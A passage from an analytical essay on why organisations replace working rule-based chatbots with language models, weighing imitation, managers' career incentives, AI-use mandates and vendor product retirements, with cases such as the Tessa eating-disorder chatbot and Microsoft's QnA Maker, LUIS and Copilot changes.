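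BCG worded its question differently and got far lower figures than IBM. For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), it asked 640 chief executives which of several statements best described how they felt about investing in AI. In the UK, 26% chose "pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 23% in the United States and 3% in India. IBM's figures were 62% for the UK and Ireland (*2025 CEO study*, 2025) and 69% for India (*Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation*).

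The surveys were about a year apart and had different samples, but the wording probably explains most of the gap. An executive who is confident about AI overall but has once or twice bought something out of fear would agree with IBM's statement and choose a statement other than the one about fear from BCG's list. Fear of falling behind seems to be a common motive but seldom the main one.

The fear of falling behind may be growing. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026) found that 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared their business was missing opportunities through underinvestment. The figure was 53% a year earlier, according to UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*. However, IBM, BCG and Cisco all sell AI products or advice, so they benefit when customers are afraid of being late.

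There are signs that disappointing results do little to reduce enthusiasm, and these are more telling than the stated fears. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected that by 2026 advanced AI would mainly drive growth, rather than savings or experiments. IBM's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that only 10% said it did in 2026, yet nearly three-quarters expected it to by 2030. Part of the shortfall may come from a change of definition, since "advanced AI" meant generative AI in the first survey and AI agents in the latest one. BCG also asked 2,360 executives what they would do if their AI investments failed to produce the desired financial results within twelve months. Only 6% would pull back, but 70% chose an answer that combined staying the course with making strategic changes, so the responses don't necessarily show indifference to results. Patience could also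 be reasonable if the gains take three years to arrive, as they did in Wang's study.

Executives' stated motives can't show that they are imitating one another, though they can show that many spend money without waiting for a calculation like the one in the previous section. "Falling behind" may mean looking old-fashioned or losing customers to a rival with a better service. In IBM's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), 61% of chief executives said that competitive advantage depends on who has the most advanced generative AI. If they are right, fear of falling behind is ordinary commercial judgement. People also don't always know why they made a decision, and none of these survey questions was about replacing a rule-based system.

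### What companies tell investors

Researchers can also compare what companies tell investors with what they do. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used language models to classify transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. The industries where companies talked most about using generative AI were also those whose job advertisements mentioned it most. So the talk has some connection to practice, at least at the industry level. But a company can advertise an AI job for the same reason that it mentions AI to investors, and a match across industries doesn't show that any particular company does what it says.

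Schubert's main result favours an explanation based on skills rather than imitation. Companies that hired more remote workers in 2021 and 2022 later adopted more generative AI. To test whether the link was causal, Schubert used differences in how far competition for workers had pushed companies into offering remote work. A rise of 10 percentage points in remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by about 0.4 percentage points. Remote work had led companies to hire people with technical and managerial skills, and those skills made generative AI easier to adopt. Imitation alone would not predict this pattern, but the pattern is compatible with a weaker version of the view, in which every company feels the same pressure and the better-equipped ones can act on it sooner.

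Some companies have claimed to use AI that they didn't have. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by saying that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help.

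These companies evidently thought a reputation for using AI was worth a legal risk. A handful of cases can't show how common such claims are, since regulators pursue only those they detect and can prove. The cases also complicate the imitation view. If a company can win approval just by talking about AI, as the press mentions in Wang's study suggest, it has less reason to replace a working system. It could keep its rules, add a small language model for a minor task and call the whole system an AI assistant.

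### When copying is sensible

Defenders of imitation can reply that copying is often a good way to learn. In the cascade model, a firm that relies on its own trial is wrong 30% of the time, while one that joins an established cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. The copier gains a little, but later firms lose out because they never learn what the copier's trial found. Abrahamson holds that managers follow fashions partly to find techniques for real problems, and that a fashion can be a form of collective learning.

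Waiting for certainty is also risky, because companies that invest too late may lose customers to competitors with newer services (Moser, 2011, *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return*). A company that adopts what its peers use can also hire people who already know the technology.

How much a company learns by copying a rival depends on what it can see. A rival would have seen Alibaba give an AI agent to all its customer service workers, but might not have known how tightly Alibaba had restricted the agent during the experiment. A company that copied the agent without the restrictions would take on more risk than Alibaba had tested. Similarly, a company can copy a competitor's chatbot without knowing that fixed rules still make the decisions behind it.

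### What the view predicts

If imitation is the main cause, adoption should depend more on peers and publicity than on results. Simultaneous adoption is not enough to show this, because every company gained access to much better language models at about the same time, and many would have switched together even if none had looked at the others. A proper test would compare companies with similar enquiries, costs and skills but different exposure to adopters, for example because only some have directors who also sit on the boards of firms that have switched. If the imitation view is right, the more exposed companies will switch sooner, including those whose rules were working well.

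The imitation view also predicts that companies will first replace the systems outsiders can see. They would replace a customer-facing chatbot before an internal scheduling program, even if the scheduling program is more expensive to maintain. They would also announce launches more readily than they measure error rates, because launches earn approval. The sound-trade view predicts instead that companies will start where the savings are largest and test carefully before they expand.

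The three motives for copying should also lead to different reactions to bad results. Companies in a cascade should change course quickly once someone publishes convincing evidence, because they copied others only to learn what works. Companies following a fashion should lose interest when the press and consultants move on to something newer, even if their own system is doing well. Those seeking legitimacy should keep a disappointing system for as long as their peers keep theirs. Cancelled projects are therefore consistent with the imitation view, and their timing can help show which motive led a company to copy.

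Particular people decide to copy other organisations, though the account so far treats each organisation as if it had a single mind. A manager may copy what others are doing because a failure does less damage to a career when others have failed in the same way.

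## The view that the switch serves careers inside the organisation

The third explanation is that organisations replace working rule-based systems because the people who make the decision benefit, whether or not the organisation does. Economists call this an agency problem. Owners and boards rely on managers, who know more about the work and have their own careers to look after.

An airline's head of customer service might run a scripted bot that works well. Keeping it accurate means correcting a paragraph every few months, and hardly anyone outside the team notices when its answers are right. Replacing it brings a launch, a bigger budget and experience that other employers may want. If the new system misleads customers, the complaints build up over months, and by then someone else may have the job.

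### Failing together and failing alone

The switch can also protect managers from blame. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. This behaviour, which economists call reputational herding, is rational for the managers but wastes information that society could use.

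*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version of the model. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody, including the managers, knows which. A smart manager's private evidence is informative, while a dumb manager's is noise. If both managers are smart, they see the same evidence. Once the result is known, employers estimate how likely each manager is to be smart, and the managers care only about that estimate.

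Suppose the first manager has switched to a language model, but the second manager's own trial favours keeping the rules. In this invented example, half of all managers are smart, smart managers' evidence is right 80% of the time, and the models were equally likely to work or fail at the outset. If employers assume that each manager followed their own evidence, they will put these probabilities on the second manager being smart:

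| Second manager's choice | Models work | Models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules | 13% | 53% |
| Switch | 65% | 46% |

The 13% comes from Bayes' rule. The managers disagreed, so they can't both be smart. The second was wrong, which leaves three possibilities:

- only the second is smart: 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025
- only the first is smart: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1
- neither is smart: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

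The chance that the second manager is smart is therefore 0.025 / 0.1875, or about 13%. If both managers switch and the models fail, the same evidence may have misled two smart managers, so employers put the chance at 46%.

The two managers' evidence conflicts and is equally credible, so the models have an even chance of working. Keeping the rules then gives the second manager an average reputation of 33%, against 56% for switching. In this example, the manager would have to be about 88% sure that the models will fail before keeping the rules became the better choice. If employers come to expect copying, they learn nothing from the second manager's decision, and the manager's reputation stays at 50%.

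Firms in an information cascade copy others because they want the right result, but here a manager may copy despite expecting a bad one. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that this can happen even if smart managers don't see the same evidence, as long as most people already think the technology will probably work. Suppose all the evidence together implies that a switch has a 60% chance of saving $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $2 million. The organisation should turn it down, because the switch loses $200,000 on average. But a manager whose reputation depends on predicting correctly will favour it, since it will probably work.

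Chief executives may face similar pressure from investors. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) showed that concern for the current share price can lead managers to do what the stock market favours even when they have better information. These papers show that such behaviour can be rational, but not how common it is. They also explain why managers follow others in switching better than why anyone switches first, because the first manager to switch has no one to share the blame with.

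### Why few people check a popular technology

An organisation might hope that its staff would discover a bad technology before it did much damage. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, models why they might not look. The model has one manager and a large group of workers, some of whom can use a new technology. If it is good, it raises their output, and if it is bad, those who use it produce nothing. Events happen in this order:

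1. The manager commits to a policy on how many failed workers to replace.
2. Everyone learns how many workers can use the technology.
3. Each of those workers decides whether to investigate it, which takes effort and sometimes gives the wrong answer.
4. Each decides whether to use it, and those who do get extra pay immediately.
5. The results come in, and the manager replaces some of the workers who produced nothing.

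The manager can't see who investigated. Replacing staff also costs more per person as the number rises, because the supply of qualified people nearby runs out.

Let π be the chance that the technology is good, ε the chance that an investigation gives the wrong answer, and γ the chance that a failed worker loses their job. The job is worth v to the worker, investigating costs c, and using the technology brings extra pay of w. A worker will investigate only if:

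(1 − π)(1 − ε)γv ≥ c + [πε + (1 − π)(1 − ε)]w

The left side is the expected benefit of catching a bad technology and so keeping the job. The right side is the effort plus the extra pay the worker expects to give up, because a negative finding means not using the technology.

Suppose a worker normally produces 100, or 120 with a good technology. Let π be 0.9, ε 0.1, c 5, w 10 and v 200. Investigating raises expected output per worker from 108 to 115.2, a gain greater than the effort it takes. But the condition becomes 18γ ≥ 6.8, so workers will investigate only if a worker who fails has at least a 38% chance of losing their job.

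A manager can credibly threaten to replace about four of ten people who use the technology, but if ten thousand use it, replacing almost 4,000 at once may cost more than the investigations are worth. If it does, the threat isn't credible and nobody investigates, so a technology can do more harm by being useful to more people.

How soon this happens depends on whether the manager can make a binding threat. With the numbers above, the threat remains worthwhile until each replacement costs on average about 19 times a worker's normal output, because a bad technology gets past an investigation only 1% of the time and the manager seldom has to replace anyone. A manager who could back down after a mass failure might do so even if replacements cost much less than that, although Tenev reports similar results from an earlier version of the model in which the same situation recurs.

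A worker who discovers that the technology is flawed may keep using it, because if everyone else uses it too, the worker gets the extra pay and runs no risk of dismissal. One person could investigate and warn the others before they choose, but people may be hard to dissuade once everyone has adopted a technology. Tenev's main example is the formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Practitioners were widely dissatisfied with it by 2006, but traders who preferred other models had trouble convincing their banks' risk controllers.

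Tenev also applies the model to generative AI, but acknowledges that this is more speculative. After a firm succeeds in using a language model to write code, which it can test quickly, it may use one to summarise complex legal documents before anyone has shown that the model does this reliably. If everyone is using AI, workers "may see little personal downside" in doing the same.

The model is less useful for explaining why an organisation replaces a phone menu. A few easily identified people usually make that decision, and one of Tenev's remedies is to hold an identifiable person, such as the most senior user, accountable. The model better explains why the many employees who work with a new system might not report its faults.

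### Fashionable skills and old rules

Engineers may also choose a technology because it will look good on a CV, a practice programmers call "résumé-driven development". *Résumé-Driven Development* (Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2020 survey of 591 people about the practice. Of these, 130 answered as people who hire and 558 as software professionals or students (97 answered as both).

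Among the software professionals and students, 82% believed using trending technologies in their daily work made them more attractive to employers, but only about 42% thought it made them better developers. About 20% had knowingly chosen a trending technology that was not ideal for the job.

About 60% of those who hire agreed that trends influence their job advertisements, and 49% thought that old technology puts applicants off. But when asked which applicant would suit their team better, 39% chose the one with experience of established technologies, 20% chose the one with experience of the latest, and the rest had no preference. Engineers may therefore overestimate how much fashionable experience helps them, but their belief that it helps can still affect what they build.

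The survey only modestly supports the idea that such motives decide most projects. Respondents ranked four influences on their choice of technology, with 4 the most important. The system's requirements averaged 3.54, the skills of current staff 3.06 and trending technologies 1.72, though people may not admit to self-interest, even anonymously. About 90% of respondents lived in Germany, and the survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how strongly engineers now want experience with language models.

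This belief puts people who maintain rule-based systems at a disadvantage. Their best work prevents problems, which is hard to describe in an interview, and their knowledge of the rules may be of no use to another employer.

### Orders to use AI

In 2025 and 2026 some companies made using AI a formal part of the job. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, announced in a March 2025 memo that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. The memo also called for AI exploration to dominate the prototype phase of projects. Teams that wanted more staff or resources first had to show that AI couldn't do the work, according to BetaKit's *Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job*. Lütke doubted that opting out was feasible and called stagnation "slow-motion failure" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

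Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's head of personnel told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes a similar ranking at Amazon, which some employees climbed by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks. Both leaderboards have since closed.

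Some employees inflate their AI use out of fear rather than ambition. Amazon told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they were using extra tokens to avoid being seen using too few. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that 26 employees have sued Meta, alleging that it considered AI use when choosing whom to lay off.

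Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers in October 2026. The accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), stresses outcomes over tools. According to Tilo, Amazon's engineering leaders called measures such as token use "deeply flawed" but said they had correlated well with the results that matter. They asked engineers whose work does not benefit from AI to document why, and called such a result "a finding, not a failing". They also advised managers to look at the teams in the bottom tenth for AI adoption, and warned that people who don't adopt it are falling behind. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) argues that when adoption affects careers, staff share negative findings only in private, so leaders manage the programme on filtered evidence.

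The best measurement of the effects of such pressure comes from a Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full text of every query its employees sent to an internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8% of employees tried it. The company then ordered about 5,000 of them to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for those who repeatedly fell short.

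Another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant in the month after the order. But 95% of users submitted no more than 220 queries, and 12% submitted exactly 200. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31% of them were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

After three months the company halved the target, but its branches told their staff at different times, and some never did that year. The researchers compared branches and estimated that the lower target cut queries by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The timing of the announcements was not random, but sales had followed similar trends across branches beforehand, which makes a causal reading more plausible.

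These policies cover employees' own use of AI, and none requires a team to scrap a scripted bot, but they could still influence that choice. A manager whose review includes AI use has a reason to prefer a project that uses a language model, and a team that must start with an AI prototype may never seriously consider improving the old rules.

### Counting customers who give up

Customer service has its own measure that can make a bad switch look good. The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gives up counts as a success, just like one whose problem the bot solved. Here is an invented comparison over 1,000 contacts:

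| | Scripted bot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 400 | 450 |
| Customer leaves without a solution | 100 | 250 |
| Customer reaches a human | 500 | 300 |
| Containment rate | 50% | 70% |

A manager could report that containment rose by 20 percentage points and staff handled 200 fewer contacts. But assuming staff solve every problem that reaches them, the number of customers who get help falls from 900 to 750.

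A scripted bot that fails to recognise a question often passes the customer to a human, which also lowers containment, whereas a language model that gives a convincing wrong answer may raise containment because the customer leaves satisfied. If that customer later misses a refund deadline, the error is either missing from the figures or recorded months later as a separate complaint.

Containment doesn't always favour language models, because a phone menu with no way to reach a human could score close to 100%. In October 2026 New York City's consumer protection agency proposed rules against automated customer service, including old phone menus as well as AI, that traps people in "doom loops". An organisation can avoid the problem by checking whether customers got what they needed, for example by asking them a week later or counting repeat contacts. But better measures don't guarantee a different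 decision, as Alibaba's response to its lower ratings showed.

### Failures that cost jobs, and staff who resist

A failed switch can also damage careers. Tenev's model predicts that a large enough group of workers will escape punishment entirely, but Tenev concedes that many financial employees lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis. Tenev answers that no single worker could have prevented the crisis by refusing to use the standard formula, so the risk of losing a job gave nobody a reason to refuse. This argument is weaker for a manager who personally chose a chatbot, because if it misleads customers and the story reaches the press, colleagues and future employers will know whose project it was.

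Many employees are also less keen on AI than the career view might suggest. More than 1,000 Amazon employees have signed *AI Open Letter*, organised by the staff climate group AECJ, to demand a more responsible rollout of AI. The medical-device company had to threaten fines to get most of its staff to try an assistant that could cut a salesperson's preparation time from 40–60 minutes to about 10. Companies would not need quotas if AI experience were valuable enough to people's careers.

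Using a company's internal assistant adds much less to a CV than launching a chatbot for millions of customers. The career benefits probably go mainly to those who choose and build the systems, while other staff have to learn new tools and may fear that AI will replace them. Employees can therefore resist the switch even when their managers are enthusiastic about it. Such resistance still counts against the idea that engineers in general are promoting language models to improve their own prospects.

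### Where careers should matter most

If career motives are important, switching should be most common where the manager who makes the decision will have left the job before the errors are discovered. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may complain within days, but one who gets a wrong answer about a pension may not find out for years, by which time the manager may have been promoted. On the sound-trade view, switching should also be more common where customers are slow to notice errors, but there is no reason for the manager's expected time in the job to matter.

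Tenev argues that workers would investigate new technology if their pay depended on what they eventually produced, for example through bonuses that the firm could reclaim. Owners who run their own companies already have this incentive because they bear the later costs themselves. The career view therefore predicts less harmful switching in owner-run firms than in similar firms with salaried managers. Established managers should also be more willing to decide differently from their peers. According to *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a high reputation gives decision makers more confidence in their own evidence and protects them if things go wrong.

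Career motives should also affect when organisations abandon a bad system. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev) models managers who delay ending a failing project because doing so would reveal that they had chosen badly. When a shock forces many others to end their projects, these managers end theirs too, because their bad choice is then harder to detect. Reversals should therefore come in clusters, perhaps after a prominent company such as the software firm Salesforce changes course.

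A change of manager should have a similar effect. A successor's reputation does not depend on the launch, and they may even gain by exposing its faults. But the organisation can return to the old rules only if it has kept them and a supplier still supports the software they run on.

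## The view that vendors drive the switch

Many organisations rent the software behind their chatbots, so the supplier can add features, change the price or end support. The fourth explanation is that many of these organisations gave up their rules because the supplier changed or withdrew the product, not because they decided to.

### How a scripted chatbot came to give diet advice

A clear example is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers developed it from Student Bodies, an online programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The programme worked better when a person moderated it, but moderators cost too much to use with large numbers of people. The researchers therefore wrote an introduction and eight conversations for a chatbot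 to deliver, on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. X2AI, now called Cass, supplied the software.

The researchers used rules so that they could control the replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said AI "isn't ready for this population", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

Some of the prewritten replies were still harmful. When the bot asked users to describe when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when they were underweight, and the bot sent a stored reply praising them for recognising a moment of confidence. Over six months the team reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users and replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording. The team found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments it reviewed from 10 March 2020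 onwards. Reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours in total.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues then tested Tessa in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). They assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list, and followed them for six months.

| Outcome, chatbot compared with waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
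|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | 0.20 standard deviations lower | 0.19 lower |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | 0.29 standard deviations lower | no significant difference |
| Belief in a thin ideal, depression, anxiety | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The effects on symptoms were small, but the last row matters more for prevention. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had remained free of a disorder, odds 2.13 times as high would mean that about 89% of those given the chatbot would have done so. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59), and a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether Tessa worked better than other kinds of help.

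In 2022 Cass added generative AI to Tessa as part of what the company's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature". Tessa could now compose answers that nobody had written or reviewed, which the version tested in the trial could not do.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American charity that had funded Tessa's development, was offering the bot to the public. In March 2023 it told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that these were two separate decisions. In May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It gave her tips on losing weight, including a weekly target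 and a daily calorie limit. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on 30 May 2023.

Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA "would not have approved" it. Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both may be right, since a contract can permit upgrades that the supplier never announces. Neither described NEDA weighing the risk of unscripted answers against the benefit of answering more questions, as the sound-trade view would require.

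In October 2022 NEDA had passed on an earlier complaint from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation. Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with healthy ones. Rauws said that this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. According to Chan and colleagues, the supplier's platform had its own ready-made functions, including one for recognising and responding to questions, which ran alongside the researchers' conversations. The snack advice may therefore have been a script from the supplier, which would make both accounts true, though neither side has confirmed this.

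Rauws also said that NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023 and that Cass dealt with it immediately. Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before Maxwell did, but may not have realised it was generated.

Cass provided Tessa for free, so NEDA probably had little bargaining power. Most companies that pay for a chatbot have more. But the case does show that a supplier can end a rule-based system by adding to it. Once Tessa could generate some of its answers, nobody could guarantee that a person had written every reply, even though all the old scripts were still there.

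Other groups working on eating disorders still use rule-based chatbots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one for people awaiting treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which is in public use in both countries. Researchers designed both bots, as they had Tessa, so the field as a whole had not abandoned scripted chatbots.

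### When a supplier retires the product

A supplier can also stop running the old software, as Microsoft has done with two tools that companies used to build chatbots. QnA Maker matched a customer's question to a stored answer, and LUIS (Language Understanding Intelligence Service) matched a message to an intent.

| Product | End of service | Replacement Microsoft recommended |
|---|---|---|
| QnA Maker | 31 March 2025, partly extended to 31 October 2025 | Custom question answering |
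| LUIS | 30 September 2025, partly extended to 31 March 2026 | Conversational language understanding |
| Custom question answering | 31 March 2029 | Foundry models |

Microsoft (2022) told customers with "heavy dependencies" on QnA Maker that it would not move the March 2025 deadline. It later did, citing customer feedback (Fraser, 2025, *Announcing the Extension of Some QnA Maker Functionality*). LUIS customers also got more time, but from 31 March 2026 any request to LUIS would return an error message (Fraser, 2025, *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality*). A bot that still depended on LUIS would stop understanding customers on that date, even if it had worked well until then.

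These first two retirements give the vendor view only limited support. Microsoft announced both in 2022, and its advice to QnA Maker customers dates from May, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Suppliers have always retired old software, and these replacements did much the same job as the originals. A QnA Maker customer who followed Microsoft's advice could go on giving stored answers.

The third retirement, unlike the first two, directs users to language models. Microsoft now tells users of custom question answering to move existing work to Foundry models, its catalogue of AI models, and to start all new projects there. It may also be retiring the related intent-matching product. *Model lifecycle*, a page for Microsoft's Chinese cloud service, lists a version of that product from September 2022 as the latest and gives 31 March 2029 as the date when bots using it expire. A company that started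 with QnA Maker and followed every recommendation would therefore have moved its stored answers to a second product and then, by 2029, replaced that product with a language model, even if its customers had asked the same questions throughout.

Customers don't always know how a product's retirement will affect them. In February 2026, a customer who had seen two different closing dates for Language Studio, the website where companies edit these bots, asked on Microsoft's forum whether bots already in use would stop working (Mohammad, 2026, *Clarification needed*). The documentation Mohammad cited indicated that they would keep working, because only the editing website was closing. A customer who read it less carefully might have started an unnecessary migration.

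When a supplier retires a product, its customers have to leave it, but they do not have to adopt a language model. A customer could move its questions and answers to another supplier, or run open-source software on its own computers. It could also use a model only to interpret messages and keep its stored answers. All of these take work, though, and the supplier's recommended route is usually the easiest to find. Households have even less choice when Amazon and Google replace their older voice assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home.

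### When the model comes with the subscription

Suppliers can also add a language model to a product customers already buy. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Australian Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans, which include Word and Excel. Microsoft raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159, and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft a year later. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them that they had to accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but subscribers found out about it only if they began to cancel. If all 2.7 million had paid the increase for a year,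 Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million more, though some of them will have cancelled or found the Classic plan.

Microsoft later offered Australian subscribers a refund if they moved to the Classic plan, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. As of late July 2026, Microsoft was still contesting the case and the court had not ruled. The law firm Maddocks reports in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) that Microsoft admits leaving the Classic plan out of its emails. Microsoft argues that the plan was a temporary offer to keep departing customers, and that delivering new features is "the essence of a subscription software model". Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have difficulty persuading the court, because the case concerns what Microsoft told subscribers about their options, not whether software should improve.

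Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the same change in July 2026 and has made no finding, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, British subscribers got Copilot at no extra cost until their term ended, when Microsoft automatically moved them to a more expensive plan unless they acted.

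Both cases concern home users, and Copilot did not replace a scripted system in Word. They show that a supplier can get language models to millions of people who never asked for one, but not that organisations lose their rule-based systems this way. A separate CMA inquiry into Microsoft's business software, which more than a million British businesses and public bodies use, is more relevant to organisations. In *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, the CMA asks whether bundles, default settings and limits on compatibility make it harder to change supplier. In October 2026 it proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow rules on bundles and compatibility (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

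Bundling can make an organisation drop a better rule-based system even when its managers calculate carefully. Suppose a scripted bot is worth $50,000 a year to a company and costs $20,000, while a language model is worth $35,000 and costs $10,000. The company will use only one of them. If the supplier includes the model in an office software package and raises the price of the package by $10,000, the company pays for the model whether or not it uses it. These invented figures give the following yearly gains:

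| | Model sold separately | Model included in the package |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the scripted bot | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Use the language model | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The company keeps its bot if the products are priced separately and switches if they are sold as a package, although neither system has changed. The manager can truthfully report saving $20,000 on the bot, while the $10,000 appears in another budget as a higher price for office software.

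### Old tools under new names

Some suppliers have kept the old tool and changed its name. In June 2025, Microsoft presented an "intent triage agent" and an "exact question-answering agent" (Microsoft, 2025). The first used conversational language understanding, the successor to LUIS, and the second used custom question answering, the successor to QnA Maker. Microsoft has also renamed the wider product family, saying that developers increasingly use these services to build "agentic applications".

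Because of relabelling, there may be fewer real switches than the announcements suggest. A company that reports launching an AI agent may still be sending customers text that its staff wrote. The word "exact" suggests that Microsoft expected some customers to want fixed replies, but the company now plans to retire the tool behind the exact answers.

### What suppliers gain

Suppliers have at least three financial reasons to prefer language models. One is that they usually sell access to a model by the token, so their income grows with every conversation, whereas a stored reply costs almost nothing to send. In customer service the sums can be small, because the tokens for a whole conversation may cost less than a cent. The motive is stronger for suppliers of the most expensive models, and for companies that sell a finished customer service agent for well above the cost of its tokens.

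Suppliers have also spent heavily on data centres and need customers to use them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Microsoft's AI ambitions came with hidden costs*, reported in June that shareholders were suing Microsoft over its spending on AI and cloud computing, after costs soared, growth in its cloud business slowed and its share price fell sharply. This pressure gives Microsoft a reason to promote its models, but it can't explain retirements it announced four years earlier.

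The third reason is the expense of maintaining two products that do similar work. When it announced the end of QnA Maker, Microsoft said that all later improvements would go to the replacement only. Simple arithmetic shows why a supplier may retire a product that its customers prefer. Suppose N customers each bring in a profit of a from the old product, before a fixed upkeep cost of F. If the supplier retires it, a share s of them will move to the new product, which brings in b from each. The new product's own upkeep doesn't count, because the supplier is paying for it anyway. Retirement pays if:

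sNb > Na − F

With invented values of 1,000 customers, a = $1,000, b = $1,500, s = 0.6 and F = $200,000, the supplier earns $800,000 by keeping the old product and $900,000 by retiring it. It gains from retiring the product even though 400 customers leave and all 1,000 might have preferred to keep it. Customers' preferences affect the decision only through s, the share who stay. That share will be high if changing supplier is difficult, which is why the CMA's questions about barriers to switching matter for the vendor view.

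### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers can answer that they are giving customers what they asked for, and the history of Tessa partly supports them. Chan and colleagues found that the bot's most common problem was its limited ability to understand replies they had not anticipated. They expected to improve the programme with machine learning once they had collected enough transcripts. Cass's new feature addressed a weakness the bot's designers had described. However, the researchers planned to evaluate the bot and gather data first, while Cass's change, if Thompson's account is right, reached users without NEDA's knowledge.

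Newer tools can also be easier to use. Among the advantages of LUIS's replacement, Fraser lists that a bot can be set up without training examples, and that it can be trained in one language and used in more than 99 others. A small organisation with customers in several countries could not write scripts in that many languages. Proponents of the sound-trade view emphasise that a supplier would have trouble selling such features if nobody found them useful.

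Another defence is that few customers still use the old products, so maintaining them would waste money that could improve the new ones. This may well be true, but the supplier holds the usage figures, and Microsoft's notices about LUIS and custom question answering include none. The extensions show that some customers still depended on QnA Maker and LUIS three years after Microsoft had announced their end. They also show that customers have some influence, although they obtained only a delay of six or seven months.

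It is hard to know how much of the demand came from customers themselves. If a supplier stops improving its rule-based product for several years, customers will lose interest in it, and the supplier can then cite this as the reason for discontinuing it.

### What the view predicts

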